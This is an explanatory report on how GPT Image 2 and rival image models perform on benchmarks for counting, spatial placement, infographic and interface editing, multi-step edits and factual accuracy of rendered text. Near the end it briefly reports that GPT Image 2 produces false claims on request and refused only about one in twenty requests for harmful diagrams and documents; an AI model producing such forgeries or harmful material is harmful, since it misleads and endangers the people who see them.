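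The rewriting also changed what the prompts described, adding snow and birch trees to those set in Finland and chalets to those set in Switzerland, whatever the topic. To test whether such additions affect the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten versions of some English prompts to two open image models that do not rewrite prompts. The additions did affect the pictures, since kangaroos became a distinctive feature of the Australian ones only with the rewritten prompts.

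None of these prompts specified exact wording, so the effect of rewriting on quoted text has to be inferred. If someone asks in Vietnamese for a café sign that reads "Quán của Mẹ" ("Mom's place"), a language model that translates the whole prompt might keep the name, turn it into English or drop the dot under the *e*. Two of the published rewrites add "no text" or "without text or logos", which could leave a street scene without any signs. However, prompt enhancement did not make the requested text less accurate in Liang and colleagues' test of Ernie-Image-Turbo, though that test covered only English and Chinese.

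*MULTITEXTEDIT* avoided most of this problem by using English instructions. Prompts written entirely in Hebrew or Arabic could give different results, and the benchmark doesn't show whether they would be better or worse. Developers who used GPT Image 1.5 through the API could read the rewritten prompt and check whether it kept the original wording. Urman and colleagues note that web interfaces don't show the rewritten prompt, so someone using ChatGPT can't easily tell whether a wrong word came from the rewriting or the image generation.

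## Object placement, counting and multi-part instructions

A prompt for a poster or an interface usually specifies more than the wording. For example, it may ask for six icons in two rows, a logo at the top left and nothing else on the page. Text position counts for only 2.5% of the *UltraText Bench* score, but other researchers have tested placement and counting directly. When they asked for a few simple shapes, GPT Image 2 met every condition in about 98% of pictures. It is much less reliable with large exact counts, rules that apply to every object in a group, and scenes whose geometry it has to work out.

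### Why many conditions are harder than one

An image is correct only if it meets every condition in the prompt, so the chance of a mistake grows with the number of conditions, just as it grows with the number of characters in the text it has to render.

Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, a benchmark of very hard prompts, describe a still life with these relations:

- A blue book has a red cup on its left and an orange bottle behind it.
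- A black phone leans against the bottle.
- A white bowl stands in front of the cup and holds a pink eraser.
- A yellow box has a green ball above it and a purple candle on its right.
- A brown wooden block is under the ball.

The prompt also specifies exactly eight objects and nothing else, but it lists ten. No picture can satisfy both requirements, yet Hu and colleagues marked GPT Image 2's picture correct and one by ByteDance's Seedream wrong. They published a machine translation of the prompt, so the original may have been consistent. If it wasn't, whoever graded GPT Image 2's picture can't have checked the total.

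Even without the total, the prompt sets 28 conditions: ten objects, a color for each and eight relations. If errors are independent, a model that meets each condition 99% of the time would get the whole picture right about 75% of the time. At 95% per condition, it would succeed about 24% of the time.

Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. The phone leans against a bottle behind the book, so a large book could hide the phone. The ball has to be above both the box and the block, which is easy if the block sits on the box but awkward if the model has already put the ball on the box.

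Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* that counting is also difficult because image models have no explicit representation of a rule such as "exactly four objects". The models learn a continuous mapping from text to pixels, which suits color schemes better than exact counts, since a table with 36 candies looks almost the same as one with 37.

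The number of conditions in a prompt seems to matter more than its length. *Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) compared the two effects on the same scale, using human grades of pictures from six models. For counting accuracy, the coefficient was −0.36 for the number of objects and conditions and +0.02 for length, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. Splitting a long prompt into shorter sentences may therefore help little if the conditions stay the same.

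Neither study tested GPT Image 2, so neither shows its most common failures. The only OpenAI model in *Imag-Eval* is DALL-E 3. Abdoli and colleagues tested Hunyuan 3.0, Ideogram 3.0, FLUX.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro). The two best, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2, lost points mainly for wrong counts and malformed objects.

### How VVRBench specifies and checks a scene

The largest test of GPT Image 2's counting and placement, VVRBench, has 10,000 prompts and uses only colored circles, squares and triangles on plain backgrounds. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark in September.

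The software that writes the prompts first places shapes on a canvas. It then lists statements that are true of the arrangement and turns some of them into a prompt. At least one picture therefore satisfies every condition, which the still life's prompt did not guarantee.

One of the paper's examples has three cyan circles, two yellow squares and two pink triangles. The prompt gives the numbers of circles and triangles, and requires as many squares as triangles. The triangles must also be in one row but not all in one column, and the circles must not all be in one row.

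Li and colleagues give each prompt a complexity score. The color, shape and exact number of a group of n objects each add

L(n) = 1 + log₂ n,

and most relations add L(N), where N is the number of objects they involve. In the example, the circles contribute 3 × L(3) = 7.75 and the triangles 3 × L(2) = 6. The squares contribute only 2 × L(2) = 4, because the prompt doesn't state their number directly. The four other conditions add 9.59, for a total of about 27.3. This total includes 2 points for keeping the triangles out of a single column, although two triangles in a row can't share a column anyway. The score is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty.

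Ordinary code then checks the picture without OCR or a model judge. It separates the colors by hue, treats each connected patch as an object, and classifies it by its outline. To check whether the circles are to the left of the squares, it compares the average horizontal positions of the two groups and requires a minimum gap. A picture passes only if it meets every condition, has the right background and contains no extra objects.

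The code can make mistakes. In an audit of pictures from weaker models, it first agreed with people on 454 of 508 conditions (89.4%). The researchers then used those same judgments to adjust it, and agreement rose to 481 (94.7%). Wrong rejections must be much rarer for GPT Image 2, because its pictures passed about 98% of the easier prompts, each containing several conditions.

### Results on VVRBench

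GPT Image 2 got 86.9% of the prompts completely right, with one attempt at each and the medium quality setting.

| Complexity | GPT Image 2 | GPT-Image-1-mini | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–16 | 97.7% | 74.1% | 49.9% |
| 16–21 | 98.2% | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| 21–26 | 91.0% | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| 26–31 | 81.8% | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| 31–48 | 65.7% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| All prompts | 86.9% | 26.4% | 19.2% |

FLUX.2-dev was the best open model in the test. GPT-Image-1-mini is a smaller OpenAI model from October 2025, so its low score doesn't show how much GPT Image 2 improved on the full-size GPT Image 1 or 1.5.

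GPT Image 2 scored 80.0% on prompts with a counting condition and 85.4% on prompts with a spatial one. The counting score covers only prompts for which the software selected a condition about number, such as twice as many circles as squares, although nearly every prompt states how many shapes to draw. Spatial conditions include order, alignment, grids and regions of the canvas.

These two figures make counting look harder than placement, but the counting prompts are also more complex on average. Li and colleagues therefore compared prompts of equal complexity. At each whole-number level c, they subtracted the model's accuracy on prompts without a given kind of condition from its accuracy on prompts with it. They then averaged the differences:

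Δ = Σ w(c) × [A_with(c) − A_without(c)],

where w(c) is the share of the prompts with that condition that fall at level c.

By this measure, GPT Image 2 scores 4.8 points lower on prompts with spatial conditions and 8.0 points higher on prompts with counting conditions. A prompt without a counting condition needs more objects or other conditions to reach the same complexity, and those are evidently harder for GPT Image 2, so the higher score surely doesn't mean that adding a counting condition makes a prompt easier to draw. The 4.8-point drop means that spatial conditions are harder for the model than the complexity formula assumes.

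Neither difference is firmly established. About a fifth of the spatial prompts had no counterpart of equal complexity. Li and colleagues found that GPT Image 2's gains were less stable when they accounted for all kinds of condition together, and they don't report whether its 4.8-point loss remained in that analysis. GPT-Image-1-mini lost 9.7 points, and its loss grew to 14.6 points in the same analysis.

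### Rules for whole groups

The researchers also made 720 harder prompts, with complexity scores from 45 to 80 and some new kinds of condition. GPT Image 2 got 10.3% of them right, and its successor, Images 2.5 Sunburst, got 21.4%.

| Condition in the harder prompts | GPT Image 2 | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct color | 99% | 3,794 |
| One group to the left of another, on average | 100% | 20 |
| Every object in one group to the left of every object in another | 79% | 281 |
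| Correct number of objects in a group | 75% | 3,794 |
| All objects the same size | 50% | 487 |
| One group a given multiple of another | 44% | 136 |
| Two groups equal in number | 43% | 266 |
| Each object contains a different object | 19% | 581 |
| Specified cells of a grid filled | 10% | 20 |
| No unrequested objects | 51% | 720 |

The model almost never gets a color wrong and usually places one object beside another correctly. It fails mostly on rules that apply to every shape in a group, where a single wrong shape breaks the rule.

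Counting errors alone could make most of these pictures wrong. The harder prompts average just over five groups each. If the model gets the number right in 75% of groups, and the errors are independent, it gets every number right in about 22% of pictures.

GPT Image 2 is particularly weak at drawing one object inside each member of a group. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image met that condition 61% of the time, although it solved fewer of the harder prompts overall. The grid result would matter for app screens and calendars, but it comes from 20 very crowded prompts, so it is weak evidence about a simple grid of six icons.

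Ticong's website test also produced extra panels, but the low pass rate for "no unrequested objects" may have a different cause. The code counts an additional copy of a requested shape as an unrequested object, so a picture with ten red squares instead of nine can fail both this condition and the one on number.

### The limits that GenOlympiad looks for

Hu and colleagues looked for prompts that leading models can't handle. They wrote examples by hand that each exposed a typical failure of GPT Image 2, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 propose about 1,600 tasks. They then used five image models, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, to help filter out the easy ones. A task could stay only if fewer than three models got full marks and the average score was either below 35 out of 100, or below 60 with at least one model scoring zero.

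The final benchmark, released in October, has 801 prompts in nine areas, including quantity, spatial reasoning, physics and text. A typical prompt is for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the images. It first answers easy questions about each image, such as whether it shows dice, and an image that fails any of them scores zero.

For most hard questions, the system marks its evidence on the picture. For example, it draws a box around each die, the judge checks the boxes, and a program then counts them and adds up the dots. This raised agreement with human answers from 68.4% to 91.5% on 117 hard questions. Having a judge count by looking alone is therefore a poor way to test counting in crowded pictures.

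GPT Image 2 got everything right on 10.2% of the tasks that the system could score. With partial credit, it averaged 23.4 out of 100. It did best on text, where it got 20.8% of tasks completely right, and worst on quantity and precision, where it got 5.2%. It got 10.1% of spatial and 3D reasoning tasks completely right.

Nano Banana Pro had the highest overall score of any image model, 23.9%, but the comparison is unfair to GPT Image 2. Hu and colleagues built the benchmark partly from GPT Image 2's failures and filtered the tasks using five models, including GPT Image 2 but not Nano Banana Pro. They acknowledge that the filtering may have lowered those five models' scores.

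### Prompts that GPT Image 2 passed and failed

The researchers' early trials are more informative than the overall score because they include successes. GPT Image 2 passed the still life. It also correctly drew the water levels in three cups after eight seconds under taps running at different speeds, and the positions of three meshing gears after a turn. It wrote OUTSIDE and INSIDE on the right surfaces of a curved strip of paper. It followed an instruction to reverse the order of four objects in a bathroom mirror, although a real mirror facing the viewer would keep their left-to-right order.

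It failed on these prompts:

- exactly 37 red candies scattered on a table
- a maze with only three routes from start to finish, each marked in a different color
- an earphone cable that passes over a pen on one side and under it on the other
- keys hidden behind a bottle and visible only in a mirror
- a cyclist cut off by the edge of the frame but fully visible in a puddle

Hu and colleagues concluded that a task is too easy if someone can describe the finished picture in words, because a language model can work out the result and rewrite the prompt. The cups fit this explanation. At 3 and 10 milliliters per second, the running taps deliver 24 and 80 milliliters in eight seconds, so the image model only has to draw one cup about a quarter full and one four-fifths full.

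GPT Image 2 drew the wrong number of candies when asked for "exactly 37 red candies". Calculating the answer in advance would not help here, because the number is already in the prompt and the model fails at drawing it.

A test of the newer GPT-Image-2.5 supports this distinction. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol language model rewrote the prompts first, the share of tasks the image model got completely right rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. The share rose from 6.5% to 55.8% on tasks that require a hidden calculation, but fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial and 3D reasoning. GPT Image 2's thinking mode also runs a reasoning model before the image model, so it will probably help more with calculation than with spatial reasoning.

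### Answering spatial questions by drawing

Following a spatial instruction is different from understanding an existing picture. *Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding in July with SpatialGen-Bench, a set of 470 questions about pictures that an image model answers by drawing. To count dice, it puts a green mark on each one, and software counts the marks. To show which way a cat is facing, it fills one of the eight outer cells of a three-by-three grid.

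GPT Image 2 correctly answered 33 of 40 counting questions (82.5%), 21 of 40 questions about the direction an object faces (52.5%) and 14 of 35 questions that required a different viewpoint (40.0%). Random guesses among eight directions would be right 12.5% of the time, so the model clearly has some ability to judge orientation. Its overall score of 54.5 was the highest of the eleven image-generating systems, but people scored 87.8. With only 40 questions, the counting score has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

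VVRBench gives the model a number in the prompt and asks it to draw that number, while SpatialGen-Bench asks it to find the number in a picture. A model can be good at one task and bad at the other. GPT Image 2 put one group of shapes to the left of another in all 20 checks in VVRBench's harder prompts, but it scored 45.7%, about chance, on true-or-false questions about how objects in a photograph relate to one another.

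Failures to follow the drawing instructions explain little of this. Of GPT Image 2's 470 responses, 253 were correct, 211 were readable but wrong, and six gave no usable answer. The model nearly always marked the picture in the requested way but often marked the wrong thing.

The software that reads the marks also affects the score. When Wang and colleagues replaced their own task-specific programs with three vision-language models, GPT Image 2's counting score on the same pictures fell to between 67.5% and 75.0%. The difference comes entirely from how the programs and models read the pictures.

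### Why the scores differ so much

Harder prompts alone can sharply lower GPT Image 2's score. It scored 86.9% on VVRBench's main prompts but 10.3% on the harder set, which uses the same kinds of shapes and the same method of checking. Its 10.2% on GenOlympiad is low for a similar reason, since that benchmark excludes most of the prompts that leading models could handle.

Partial credit also makes a large difference to scores. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 in the test by Abdoli and colleagues, which used 48 demanding descriptions of photographs, but only 23.9% on GenOlympiad. Abdoli and colleagues add points for each requirement a picture meets and subtract points for errors. FLUX.2's "car-shaped mailbox" didn't look like a car, so it would have scored zero on an all-or-nothing test, but they gave it 50 because the address, the colors and the snow were right.

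The 98% score on simple arrangements of shapes is probably too optimistic for a product photograph with the same number of conditions. Real objects overlap, cast shadows and face in particular directions, while a circle has no front or back and VVRBench's plain backgrounds leave nothing for it to blend into. A row of flat icons is much closer to what VVRBench tests.

None of these scores measures the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0. VVRBench and SpatialGen-Bench used OpenAI's API and generated one picture per prompt, without correcting mistakes. Thinking mode can check its own output, so it might detect that a picture has 36 candies and generate another. But it would have to count them correctly, and GPT Image 2, at least, got about one in six of SpatialGen-Bench's counting questions wrong.

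## Editing infographics, posters and interfaces

Designers often need to change one part of a poster or infographic, such as a price, without spoiling the rest. GPT Image 2 is among the best models at this, but its success depends heavily on the kind of edit. It can lengthen a caption and keep the rest of an infographic intact about six times in seven, but it swaps blocks of the page correctly only about one time in four. OpenAI says the model's successor, Images 2.5, edits more precisely, and voters moderately prefer it, but the detailed layout tests cover only GPT Image 2.

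### What reflow requires

Adding one step to an infographic can require changes to most of the others. Suppose an infographic shows how a bakery makes bread in four numbered boxes joined by arrows: mix, rise, shape and bake. If the baker wants to add "knead" after "mix" and the row already fills the page, the other boxes have to shrink or move. The arrow from "mix" has to end at "knead", a new arrow has to run from "knead" to "rise", and the last three boxes need new numbers.

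*INFOEDIT* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this reflow, which means moving and resizing the rest of a layout so that it still works after one part changes. When a model removes a tree from a photograph, though, the rest of the scene should usually stay as it was, and most editing benchmarks treat other changes as damage. Those benchmarks would take points off a correctly edited bread diagram for every box that moved.

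### How InfoEdit grades an edit

The InfoEdit benchmark has 1,000 infographics and 4,000 edits. Its designs include lists, processes, cycles, hierarchies and pyramids, and 81% of the infographics combine at least two such structures. Annotators wrote four instructions for each one:

- Expand the text of one element by 5 to 30 words.
- Insert one to five new elements into an existing structure.
- Swap one to three pairs of whole blocks.
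- Redraw the page in a different shape, such as portrait instead of landscape, without dropping anything.

A second annotator checked that each edit was possible and that a model couldn't complete it by pasting something into empty space. The image models received only the picture and the instruction.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether the model had made the edit and whether it had preserved everything else. An edit succeeds only if it passes both checks. Other elements may move or shrink, but they may not disappear, change their wording or lose their connections.

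To test the judge, three experts graded 800 pictures from each of three models. The judge agreed with the majority of experts on 92.0% of GPT Image 2's pictures, 93.4% of Nano Banana 2's and 98.1% of the open model HunyuanImage 3.0's. The HunyuanImage figure is the least impressive because most of that model's pictures were obvious failures.

The judge slightly overstated GPT Image 2's success rate. The experts rejected 8.7% of the pictures the judge passed and accepted 6.9% of those it failed. Applying these figures to the model's 62% success rate gives an expert-rated success rate of about 0.62 × 0.913 + 0.38 × 0.069, or 59%. The correction is far too small to change the ranking.

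### Results for the four kinds of edit

The table gives success rates in percent. The last column shows results for a language model that edited the source code of the same infographics, using the picture as a guide.

| Edit | GPT Image 2: edit made | GPT Image 2: rest intact | GPT Image 2: both | Nano Banana Pro: both | Gemini 3.1 Pro, editing code: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand text | 99.0 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 57.8 | 68.5 |
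| Insert elements | 85.4 | 80.7 | 72.0 | 40.2 | 71.0 |
| Swap blocks | 29.0 | 79.2 | 25.5 | 32.0 | 60.2 |
| Change canvas shape | 96.3 | 65.1 | 64.4 | 36.4 | 46.8 |
| Average | – | – | 62.0 | 41.6 | 61.6 |

GPT Image 2 had by far the highest average of the eight image models. Nano Banana 2 averaged 38.0%, and five of the other models averaged 5% or less. Nano Banana Pro beat GPT Image 2 by 6.5 points on swaps, a gap unlikely to be due to chance with 1,000 swaps per model.

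Many failures are easy to overlook when checking only the requested change, because GPT Image 2 makes that change but damages something else in the picture. When asked to lengthen text, it did so in 99.0% of cases, but the whole edit succeeded in 85.9%, so about 13% had the new text and damage elsewhere. The same happened in about 32% of changes to canvas shape.

The structure of the graphic also affected GPT Image 2's success rate, which was 49.3% for insertions into cycles and 67% to 79% for insertions into the other seven structures. To add a step to a cycle, the model has to open the loop, make room and close it again. The model succeeded in 59.4% of conversions from landscape to portrait and 69.1% of conversions from portrait to landscape. In a small trial with the text translated into Chinese, its average fell from 62.0% to 57.7%.

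### Where the edits go wrong

Misplacement accounts for 79% of GPT Image 2's failed swaps and 42% of its failed insertions. In an infographic about Swiss Army knives, GPT Image 2 was asked to add "Aviation", "Medical" and "Marine" between "Military" and "Outdoor" in a ring of circles. All three circles appeared, but "Marine" was on the other side of "Military", next to "Space". In a failed swap, a block called "Transfer Cycle" moved to its new place, but the block that should have replaced it disappeared.

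Lengthening text tends to damage nearby elements. The new wording was the problem in at most 4% of failed text expansions, while in 31%, one element covered another. In one edit that lengthened the "Bulk pricing" card in a grid of six, that card came out correctly, but the "Site delivery" card beside it vanished. Damage can also appear far from the edit. After a correct change to a caption about construction speed, a label at the top of a separate pyramid turned from black to white on a light background.

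When an edit changes the canvas shape, failures are more often changes in style (47%) or broken structure (38%). In one case, the model redrew a network diagram with different connections between its nodes, and a reader who hadn't seen the original would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

GPT Image 2 often misplaces the blocks it is asked to swap, but difficulty identifying them is not the main cause. When Yang and colleagues drew a numbered box around each of these blocks, the model's success rate rose only from 25.5% to 32.9%. Nano Banana Pro's rose by 3.2 points to 35.2%. The boxes did help GPT Image 2 leave the rest of the page unchanged, which it did in 92.7% of cases, up from 79.2%.

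### Editing the source code instead

Each infographic also exists as an HTML web page (800 of them) or a PowerPoint slide (200), so Yang and colleagues also had language models edit the source, which was then rendered as an image. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 61.6% this way, almost the same as GPT Image 2, but it was more than twice as successful at swaps. In the source, a block is a named object with a position, so swapping two blocks means changing their positions. An image model has to redraw both blocks, including all their text, in spaces that may have different proportions.

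GPT Image 2 did better than source-code editing at lengthening text and changing the canvas shape. When a language model edits the source code, longer text may overflow a fixed-size box, and the model can't detect this until the page is rendered. Using the better method for each kind of edit would raise the average to 70.6%.

The average for code combines very different results for HTML and PowerPoint. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 69.5% of edits to HTML pages but only 30.1% of edits to PowerPoint slides. GPT Image 2, which saw only pictures, scored about 62% on both. The procedure may explain much of the difference. For HTML, the language model rewrote the page, but for PowerPoint it received a text description of the shapes and had to write a Python function to alter them. The low score is therefore not evidence that a person would struggle to edit the same slide in PowerPoint.

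The comparison also favors code because the researchers built these pages from clean templates in which every part is easy to identify. Many real web pages are messier.

### When to keep text and layout editable

A designer who expects to rearrange a page is better off keeping it in an editable format. GPT Image 2 fails three out of four swaps, while a person with the source file can move the blocks without changing their wording.

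The same goes for a page that will need many small revisions, because the chance of damage grows with each one. If each insertion succeeds 72% of the time and the results are independent, three in a row will succeed about 37% of the time. Checking and repairing a menu with seasonal prices or a conference program with late changes would soon take more work than typing the new text.

Approved wording and artwork also belong in a separate layer. Even for the newer Images 2.5, OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns that repeated edits can change details the user wanted to keep. If a region must stay pixel-for-pixel identical, the guide recommends pasting the approved edit into the original image. A safe way to make a poster is to have the image model produce the illustration and background, then add prices, dates, legal text and logos in design software.

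Editing the picture directly makes more sense when no source file exists, or when the page needs one change and someone can compare the whole result with the original. GPT Image 2 can also produce a useful first draft of a page in a new shape. It succeeds more often than the code method, though it loses or alters something in about a third of its drafts.

### Posters with many requirements

He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Evolution*, tested more varied edits with WeGenEditBench. It has 2,740 tasks, including changes to wording, typography and layout. A model judge checks each result against a list of specific requirements before giving it scores from 0 to 5. If a text-heavy task also has requirements for the picture, the total is

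score = 0.75 × text score + 0.25 × image score.

ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro leads on text-heavy edits with a score of 4.291, against 4.132 for GPT Image 2. GPT Image 2 is better at making the requested changes to the picture (4.604 against 4.362) but worse at preserving the rest, scoring 4.031 for text and 3.919 for images against Seedream's 4.327 and 4.207.

These averages overstate how good the results would look to a client. He and colleagues counted a requirement as met if it scored at least 4. By that standard, GPT Image 2 met every requirement in only 25.0% of 280 tasks with requirements for both text and image, and Seedream did so in 27.1%. As with new images, occasional misses add up. A model that met each of ten independent requirements 87% of the time would meet all ten only about 25% of the time.

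Even high-scoring edits often contain a serious mistake. In the benchmark's section on general edits to a single picture, 644 of GPT Image 2's results scored at least 4 overall, but 48.9% of these scored 2 or less on at least one requirement. Among results that scored at least 4.5 overall, the share was 31.3%.

*PosterText* (2026), which describes a specialized model for online shops, reports that changing existing text on a poster is harder than adding or deleting text. The model has to find the right place, write the new text and restore the background around it in one step. *MIEScore* (2026), a study of edits that combine several source images, ranks GPT Image 2 first at replacing text.

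### Exact changes to slides and interface screens

Interface designers often need a change to match a specification, such as a particular shade of purple or text 1.5 times as large. In *Beyond Plausibility*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built VeriEdit-Bench to measure how well image models do this, without using a model as the judge. For each of its 1,740 edits, they changed one attribute in the source of a web page, slide, chart or vector graphic and rendered it before and after the change. The image model receives the first picture and an instruction, and software compares its output pixel by pixel with the second picture, which is the exact target.

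The fidelity score measures how much closer the edited region came to the target:

F = 100 × (q − b) / (1 − b),

where b is the share of pixels in the region that matched the target before the edit and q is the share that matched afterwards. If 20% matched before and 60% after, F is 50. A picture that comes no closer to the target scores zero.

Three other scores cover preservation of everything outside the region (P), whether the change is in the right place (L), and whether it has the right strength (M). The overall score for one edit is their harmonic mean,

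H = 4 / (1/F + 1/P + 1/L + 1/M),

which is low if any one of the four is low. A model that returned the picture unchanged would get 100 for preservation but zero overall.

GPT Image 2 came first of eleven models with an overall score of 47.1, more than twice the 21.9 of FireRed-Edit, the best open model. It was the only closed model tested, so the results don't show how it compares with Google's or ByteDance's models. It usually makes about the right amount of change but often misses the exact result. It averaged 84.5 for preservation, 84.1 for strength and 56.9 for location, but only 37.1 for fidelity.

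That fidelity score probably understates how good the pictures look. The software does not align the two pictures before comparing them, so a correctly redrawn button loses points if it is a few pixels too far to the left. InfoEdit would not penalize such a shift, but it matters to a developer checking whether a screen matches its specification.

Color is one of GPT Image 2's strengths here. In a separate measurement on 621 color edits, it scored 64.9 out of 100 for reaching the requested shade, while no open model reached 7. However, 12.5% of its pictures that scored at least 50 for color scored below 50 for preservation. The model was weak at changing the roundness of corners on web pages, a common adjustment in interface design.

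### Several edits in a row

InfoEdit and VeriEdit-Bench test one edit at a time, but designers often change the same picture several times. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 sequences of eight edits, with each edit applied to the previous result. A model judge scored every step from 0 to 10 for following the instruction and for keeping the content consistent with the original and the edits so far.

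| Model | Instruction, first edit | Instruction, eighth edit | Consistency, first edit | Consistency, eighth edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 9.02 | 7.11 | 8.72 | 5.81 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75 | 8.83 | 9.79 | 7.51 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.65 | 7.99 | 9.58 | 6.80 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.73 | 6.38 | 9.60 | 4.52 |

The scoring rule exaggerates the decline. If either score falls below 6 at any step, every later step in that sequence gets zero on both scores, on the grounds that later edits build on a faulty picture. The averages therefore mix scores from sequences that are still going well with zeros from those that have already failed.

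Since no step can score more than 10, an average of 7.11 at the eighth edit means that at least 72 of GPT Image 2's 100 sequences still had a score, and at most 28 had failed before then. The surviving sequences averaged no more than about 8.1 for consistency, down from 8.72 at the start, so the model's results drifted even in sequences that had not failed.

GPT Image 2's visual quality hardly changed, scoring 4.22 after the first edit and 4.17 after the eighth on a separate scale from 0 to 5. Users therefore can't rely on blur or other visible artifacts to notice that the content has changed.

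Both of Google's models did better than GPT Image 2 on instructions and consistency throughout, although GPT Image 2 clearly beat them on InfoEdit. The kind of edit may explain this, since the categories that Chen and colleagues use mostly concern objects, scenes and lighting, which rarely require the rest of the picture to reflow. However, corrections to TidBITS' infographic shifted icons and changed font sizes elsewhere, which suggests that GPT Image 2 also drifts on pages full of text.

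### What OpenAI says Images 2.5 improves

OpenAI presented Images 2.5 in September as better at changing only what the user requests, even in pictures with complex subjects and backgrounds. It also claimed that earlier changes are more likely to survive later ones, and that image quality doesn't degrade over a series of edits. It promised designers more complex layouts and interface concepts that preserve a given hierarchy. Users can now comment directly on the part of an image they want to change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* adds that the accuracy and layout of infographics have improved.

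Those claims address GPT Image 2's main weaknesses, but OpenAI supported the editing claims with demonstration videos rather than success rates. The comment feature may also help less than expected with rearranging a page, since GPT Image 2 failed two-thirds of the swaps in InfoEdit even with the exact blocks marked.

OpenAI's documents differ on the image quality of Flare, the faster of the two versions. The announcement says it produces higher-quality images than GPT Image 2, while the prompting guide calls its quality "comparable to GPT Image 2". The guide advises developers who switch from GPT Image 2 to test whole sequences of edits as well as single ones, and to check for unwanted changes.

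### Independent comparisons of the two models

Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* ranks models by blind votes on edits of the same picture. Sunburst scores 1,181, Flare 1,162 and GPT Image 2 1,122, each with a margin of error of 8 points. By the Elo formula, voters would prefer Sunburst to GPT Image 2 about 58% of the time, and Flare to GPT Image 2 about 56% of the time. The comparison uses each model's highest quality setting, and the prices are nearly the same. Arena's leaderboard for editing single images had the three in the same order on 9 September, according to The Rundown AI.

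*LEVI* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a picture gets credit only if it passes the whole task. The benchmark measures how faithfully models reproduce things with a checkable form, such as symbols, shapes and layouts. Sunburst passed 58.7% of the tasks, Flare 55.7% and GPT Image 2 53.2%. On layout tasks, Sunburst scored 68.4% and GPT Image 2 62.8%. The gap was larger on quantitative tasks, where Sunburst scored 48.5% and GPT Image 2 38.4%. This fits the results of Hu and colleagues for new images, where GPT-Image-2.5 also did moderately better than GPT Image 2.

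Hands-on tests are more favorable but cover less. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found the new version much better at preserving the likeness of people and pets. Willison gave Sunburst a line chart about the use of coding agents and asked it to add a raccoon scientist studying the chart. The result had a readable title, axes and line, with the raccoon at a desk in front, and also included three books with titles he hadn't requested.

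Neither the votes nor these examples can show whether Images 2.5 is better at reflow. On Artificial Analysis' board, GPT Image 2 is only 23 points ahead of Nano Banana Pro, an expected win rate of 53%, yet on InfoEdit it succeeded about one and a half times as often. Most people's edits don't require rearranging the page, so a model could improve greatly at reflow without much effect on its rating.

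## Errors of fact and forgery in images with legible text

In most of the tests so far, the prompt supplied the words. When someone asks only for an infographic about how vaccines work, the system must also choose the facts, numbers and labels. GPT Image 2 does this far better than GPT Image 1.5, but at least a quarter of its pictures failed a hard question on the knowledge tasks of BizGenEval, a benchmark of commercial graphics. GPT Image 2 also draws false claims on request. In an October test, it refused only about one in twenty requests for harmful diagrams and documents.

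### Why clean lettering can hide a mistake

Anyone can check copied text against the request, letter by letter, but only someone who knows the subject can check text the model composed. Charts from older image generators at least looked unreliable when their labels were garbled, whereas a chart with crisp labels and a wrong export figure looks the same as a correct one.

*InfoAgent* (Li, Li et al., 2026) lists three ways a polished infographic can mislead: a value has no support, a source note is missing, or a label refers to the wrong object. Its example is a callout with the right percentage and an arrow to the wrong segment of a chart. TidBITS' infographic about Apple had a similar fault. Its numbers were correct but its chart was misleading, even though the writer had supplied the source article.

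An open prompt gives the model more room for error. *Visual Generation in the New Era* asked GPT Image 2 for a biomedical infographic without specifying its content. The survey praises the result as a polished, multi-panel page that makes specialized knowledge accessible. That is good evidence of design skill, but a biologist would have to check each claim before the page counted as evidence of accuracy.

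### Worked solutions drawn as images

*Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* tested GPT Image 2 on content it had to work out itself. In the June study, image models had to draw a page with a complete solution to each of 500 competition math problems, 300 questions about a long passage and 400 school science questions. The language model GPT-5.2 read the pages, marked each step valid or invalid, and judged the final answer. GPT-5.2 also solved the same problems in plain text for comparison.

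| Task | GPT Image 2: answers | GPT Image 2: steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: steps | GPT-5.2 in text: answers | GPT-5.2 in text: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 72.8% | 84.5% | 76.1% | 41.9% | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| Long passages | 82.6% | 90.1% | 80.2% | 43.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| School science | 96.5% | 93.1% | 98.1% | 31.9% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

The study's description of GPT Image 2 as the strongest image model on every task is accurate for the steps but not for the final answers. Gemini did better on the answers in math and science, and FLUX.2 Pro did better on those about long passages, scoring 85.8%.

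The study's main warning is that correct answers often come with faulty reasoning. In the clearest case, Gemini answered 98% of the science questions correctly, but only a third of its steps were valid. A pupil who copied such a page would learn faulty reasoning along with the right answer. GPT Image 2 shows little of this pattern. In math, its steps even scored higher than its answers, probably because one bad step can make an answer wrong but barely lower the average score for the steps. The study's labeled examples of illogical steps come from Gemini, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, so they don't show what kinds of reasoning errors GPT Image 2 makes.

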